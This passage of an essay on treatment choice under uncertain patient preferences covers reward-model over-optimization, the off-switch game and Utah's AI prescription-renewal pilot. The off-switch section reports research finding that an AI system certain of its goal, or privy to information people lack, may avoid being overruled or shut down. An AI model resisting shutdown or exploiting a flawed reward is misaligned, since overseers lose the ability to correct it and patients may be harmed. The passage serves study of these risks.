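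One advantage of the modal policy is that it never compares scores calculated with different weights. Averaging 6.10 and 5.35 assumes that a point is worth the same to the patient whichever weight she has. Making the weights sum to 1 does not guarantee this. If people with a weight of 0.70 felt every difference five times as strongly as people with a weight of 0.45, A would have the higher expected benefit. The problem is smaller for utilities from a standard gamble, because death and full health anchor the scale.

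The robust policy can give up too much for safety. Suppose treatment C scores 5.95 for both efficacy and tolerability, so its overall score is 5.95 however the patient weighs the two. Since B could score as little as 5.90, the robust policy picks C. This gives up 0.25 points on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.05. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend the robust policy only where the worst case would be especially harmful.

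They also derive limits on how much worse the modal and robust policies can be than the mean policy. For the modal policy, the limit is lower when its chosen treatment is very likely to be the best and there is little uncertainty about how far apart the treatments' scores are. For our patient, the limit is 0.60 and the actual loss is 0.40. With several decisions, the limits for each decision add up. If the patient's weights are known exactly, all three policies agree.

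The main published limit on the robust policy's loss seems to be wrong. It equals the size of the plausible region times the uncertainty in the score of the treatment the policy picks. C's score has no uncertainty, so the limit is zero, but picking C leads to a loss of 0.25. The limit holds if we instead use the uncertainty in the score of the mean policy's choice. A looser limit in the same paper, which uses the largest outcome scores any treatment can have, is unaffected.

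All these limits depend on the estimated probabilities. If the preference model infers the wrong weight from our patient's answers and the true weight is 0.20, A scores 4.60 and B scores 7.40. She then loses 2.80 points under the modal policy, more than four times the supposed limit. The robust policy is also vulnerable to such errors. If her true weight is 0.95, B scores 5.15, below its supposed minimum of 5.90.

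Asking more questions doesn't help if the model's interpretation of every answer is biased in the same direction, because the calculated limit shrinks while the loss stays the same. Zitovsky and colleagues advise researchers to check how well the model predicts answers not used to fit it. This can reveal poor predictions, but as with loss aversion, two models can predict the same answers and still imply different patient values.

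### Returning more than one treatment

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) avoids estimating weights by using the smallest difference in each outcome that matters clinically. Its regime recommends a single treatment if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it returns both treatments and leaves the choice to the people involved.

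If a difference of 1 point matters for both outcomes, the regime returns both A and B, since A is better by 2 points on efficacy and worse by 4 on tolerability. If efficacy differences of less than 3 points don't matter, it returns only B. Setting these thresholds is easier than saying how much drowsiness a given amount of relief is worth, but the thresholds can still override a patient's priorities. With the 3-point threshold, even a patient who cares only about efficacy would never see A.

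The regime also returns both treatments when they hardly differ. Doctors would need to know whether that is the reason, because only a choice that involves trade-offs calls for a careful conversation about them.

Leaving a later decision open makes earlier ones harder, since the value of a first treatment depends on what follows it. Laber and colleagues consider a large family of rules that a clinician might use to choose among the treatments left open at the later stage, and keep a first treatment if at least one of those rules would justify it. This preserves choice, but a first treatment may stay on the list only because of a later decision that this patient would never make.

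In simulations, they compared this approach with rules that gave every patient the same weights. When 10% of patients faced a real conflict between outcomes, the fixed weights did well unless they were far from the patient's own. When 45% or 80% of patients faced a conflict, even slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as a clinician who always chose the worse of the returned treatments. A clinician who chose the better one 75% of the time did fairly well whatever the patient's preferences.

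The 75% figure was an assumption, though, and much of the result depends on it. In the setting with the most conflict, only 10% of patients had a single best treatment, so the regime ruled out very little, and the same clinician would have done about as well without it.

If our patient is equally likely to make a mistake with either weight, letting her choose for herself beats giving her B only if she picks the better treatment more than 81% of the time. At 75%, her expected score is 6.16, slightly less than B's 6.20. But people probably make more mistakes when the options are close. Suppose she chooses correctly 55% of the time if her weight is 0.70, where the options are close, and 95% of the time if it is 0.45. She is then right only 71% of the time overall, but her expected score is 6.24, more than B's 6.20.

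She also has a right to decide about her own body, which none of these scores include. It matters that the choice goes to her and not just to her doctor, whose priorities may differ from hers.

### Optimizing an uncertain reward

If a clinic misjudges a patient's preferences, the patient can refuse the treatment and her doctor can object to it before it does harm. A system that acts alone lacks both checks and may also search through far more options.

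Suppose one option in a thousand is terrible but has a higher estimated reward than any good option. A doctor comparing four treatments has a 0.4% chance of having such an option on the list. A system that searches 5,000 options for the highest estimated reward has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and if it does, it will choose a terrible option.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the true objective and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, the true reward rose at first and later fell. With best-of-N sampling, it followed the formula

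true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 all the improvement has gone. The estimated reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that number will not see the peak.

One remedy, similar to the robust policy, is to train several reward models and optimize the lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated over-optimization in best-of-N sampling. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), because the reward models often made the same mistakes. Using the lowest score does not protect against an error that all the models share, just as the robust policy fails when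 the true weight lies outside the plausible region.

Another remedy is to limit how far the system moves from behaviour that people have already tested. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give a guarantee for this in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). Suppose the estimated and true rewards have a correlation of r under current practice. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, then

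true gain ≥ (estimated gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

where D is a measure of how far the new policy departs from current practice. With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with D = 1 and an estimated gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least 0.375. A more ambitious policy with D = 3 and an estimated gain of 1.5 might do harm, because its lower limit is −0.375.

Zhao similarly treats a proposed medical policy's distance from past practice as an indicator of how much of it is untested. But if doctors worry more about bleeding than their patients do, a system that has to stay close to the doctors' prescriptions will keep much of that bias.

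### When a system should hand back a decision

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a system unsure of its objective can have a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose a system is considering an action that, compared with doing nothing, has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the system asks first and the person blocks the action only when it would be harmful, the expected value is 8.

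The advantage disappears if the person also blocks half of the good actions. It also disappears if the system is certain that the action is good, because it then expects any veto to be a mistake. A system therefore has no reason to ask if its model wrongly rules out the possibility that it is mistaken, as Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) extends the model to systems that have information the person lacks. It shows that such a system can sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. For example, a system that has seen an alarming test result might expect a doctor who has not seen it to block the right treatment. The obvious solution is to show the doctor the result, but that becomes difficult when the system's reasons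 are hard to explain.

Developers can also use past cases to learn when a system should defer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, describes a method that does this for breast cancer screening. In tests on British records, the method reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers needed to know which patients had cancer, and there is no comparable test for whether a system has understood a patient's preferences.

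### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system called Doctronic. A renewal costs $4 and about 190 medicines are eligible, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State officials waived the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals under a 12-month agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

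ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks about a patient's prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor. News From The States reports that the chatbot cannot start new drugs, renew controlled substances or change a treatment plan.

The system is supposed to become independent in steps. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its rules require it. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

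These numbers are enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be about 0.25%.

In the first five months of its Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company now reports 97% agreement and no adverse events. But the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. For 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Agreement is also a weak test, because if most requests were reasonable, a system that approved every request would often agree with doctors.

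Nonalgorithmic also cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found nothing in public materials showing that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot would exclude drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. Yet its drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. If the system has no access to test results, a dangerous result will not prompt it to call a doctor.

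The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news and asked officials to suspend it. They refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing each renewal. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Utah's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on.

The pilot involves little preference learning, because the patient and an earlier doctor have already chosen the drug. But in adaptive treatment, continuing a drug is also a decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

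A patient's priorities can change as well. The epilepsy patient who wants to drive again after moving to the suburbs would have no new symptoms or drug interaction to report, so the escalation rules that Medical Economics describes might not send her to a doctor. The chatbot could ask whether she would still choose the same drug today, and transfer her to a doctor if she was unsure.
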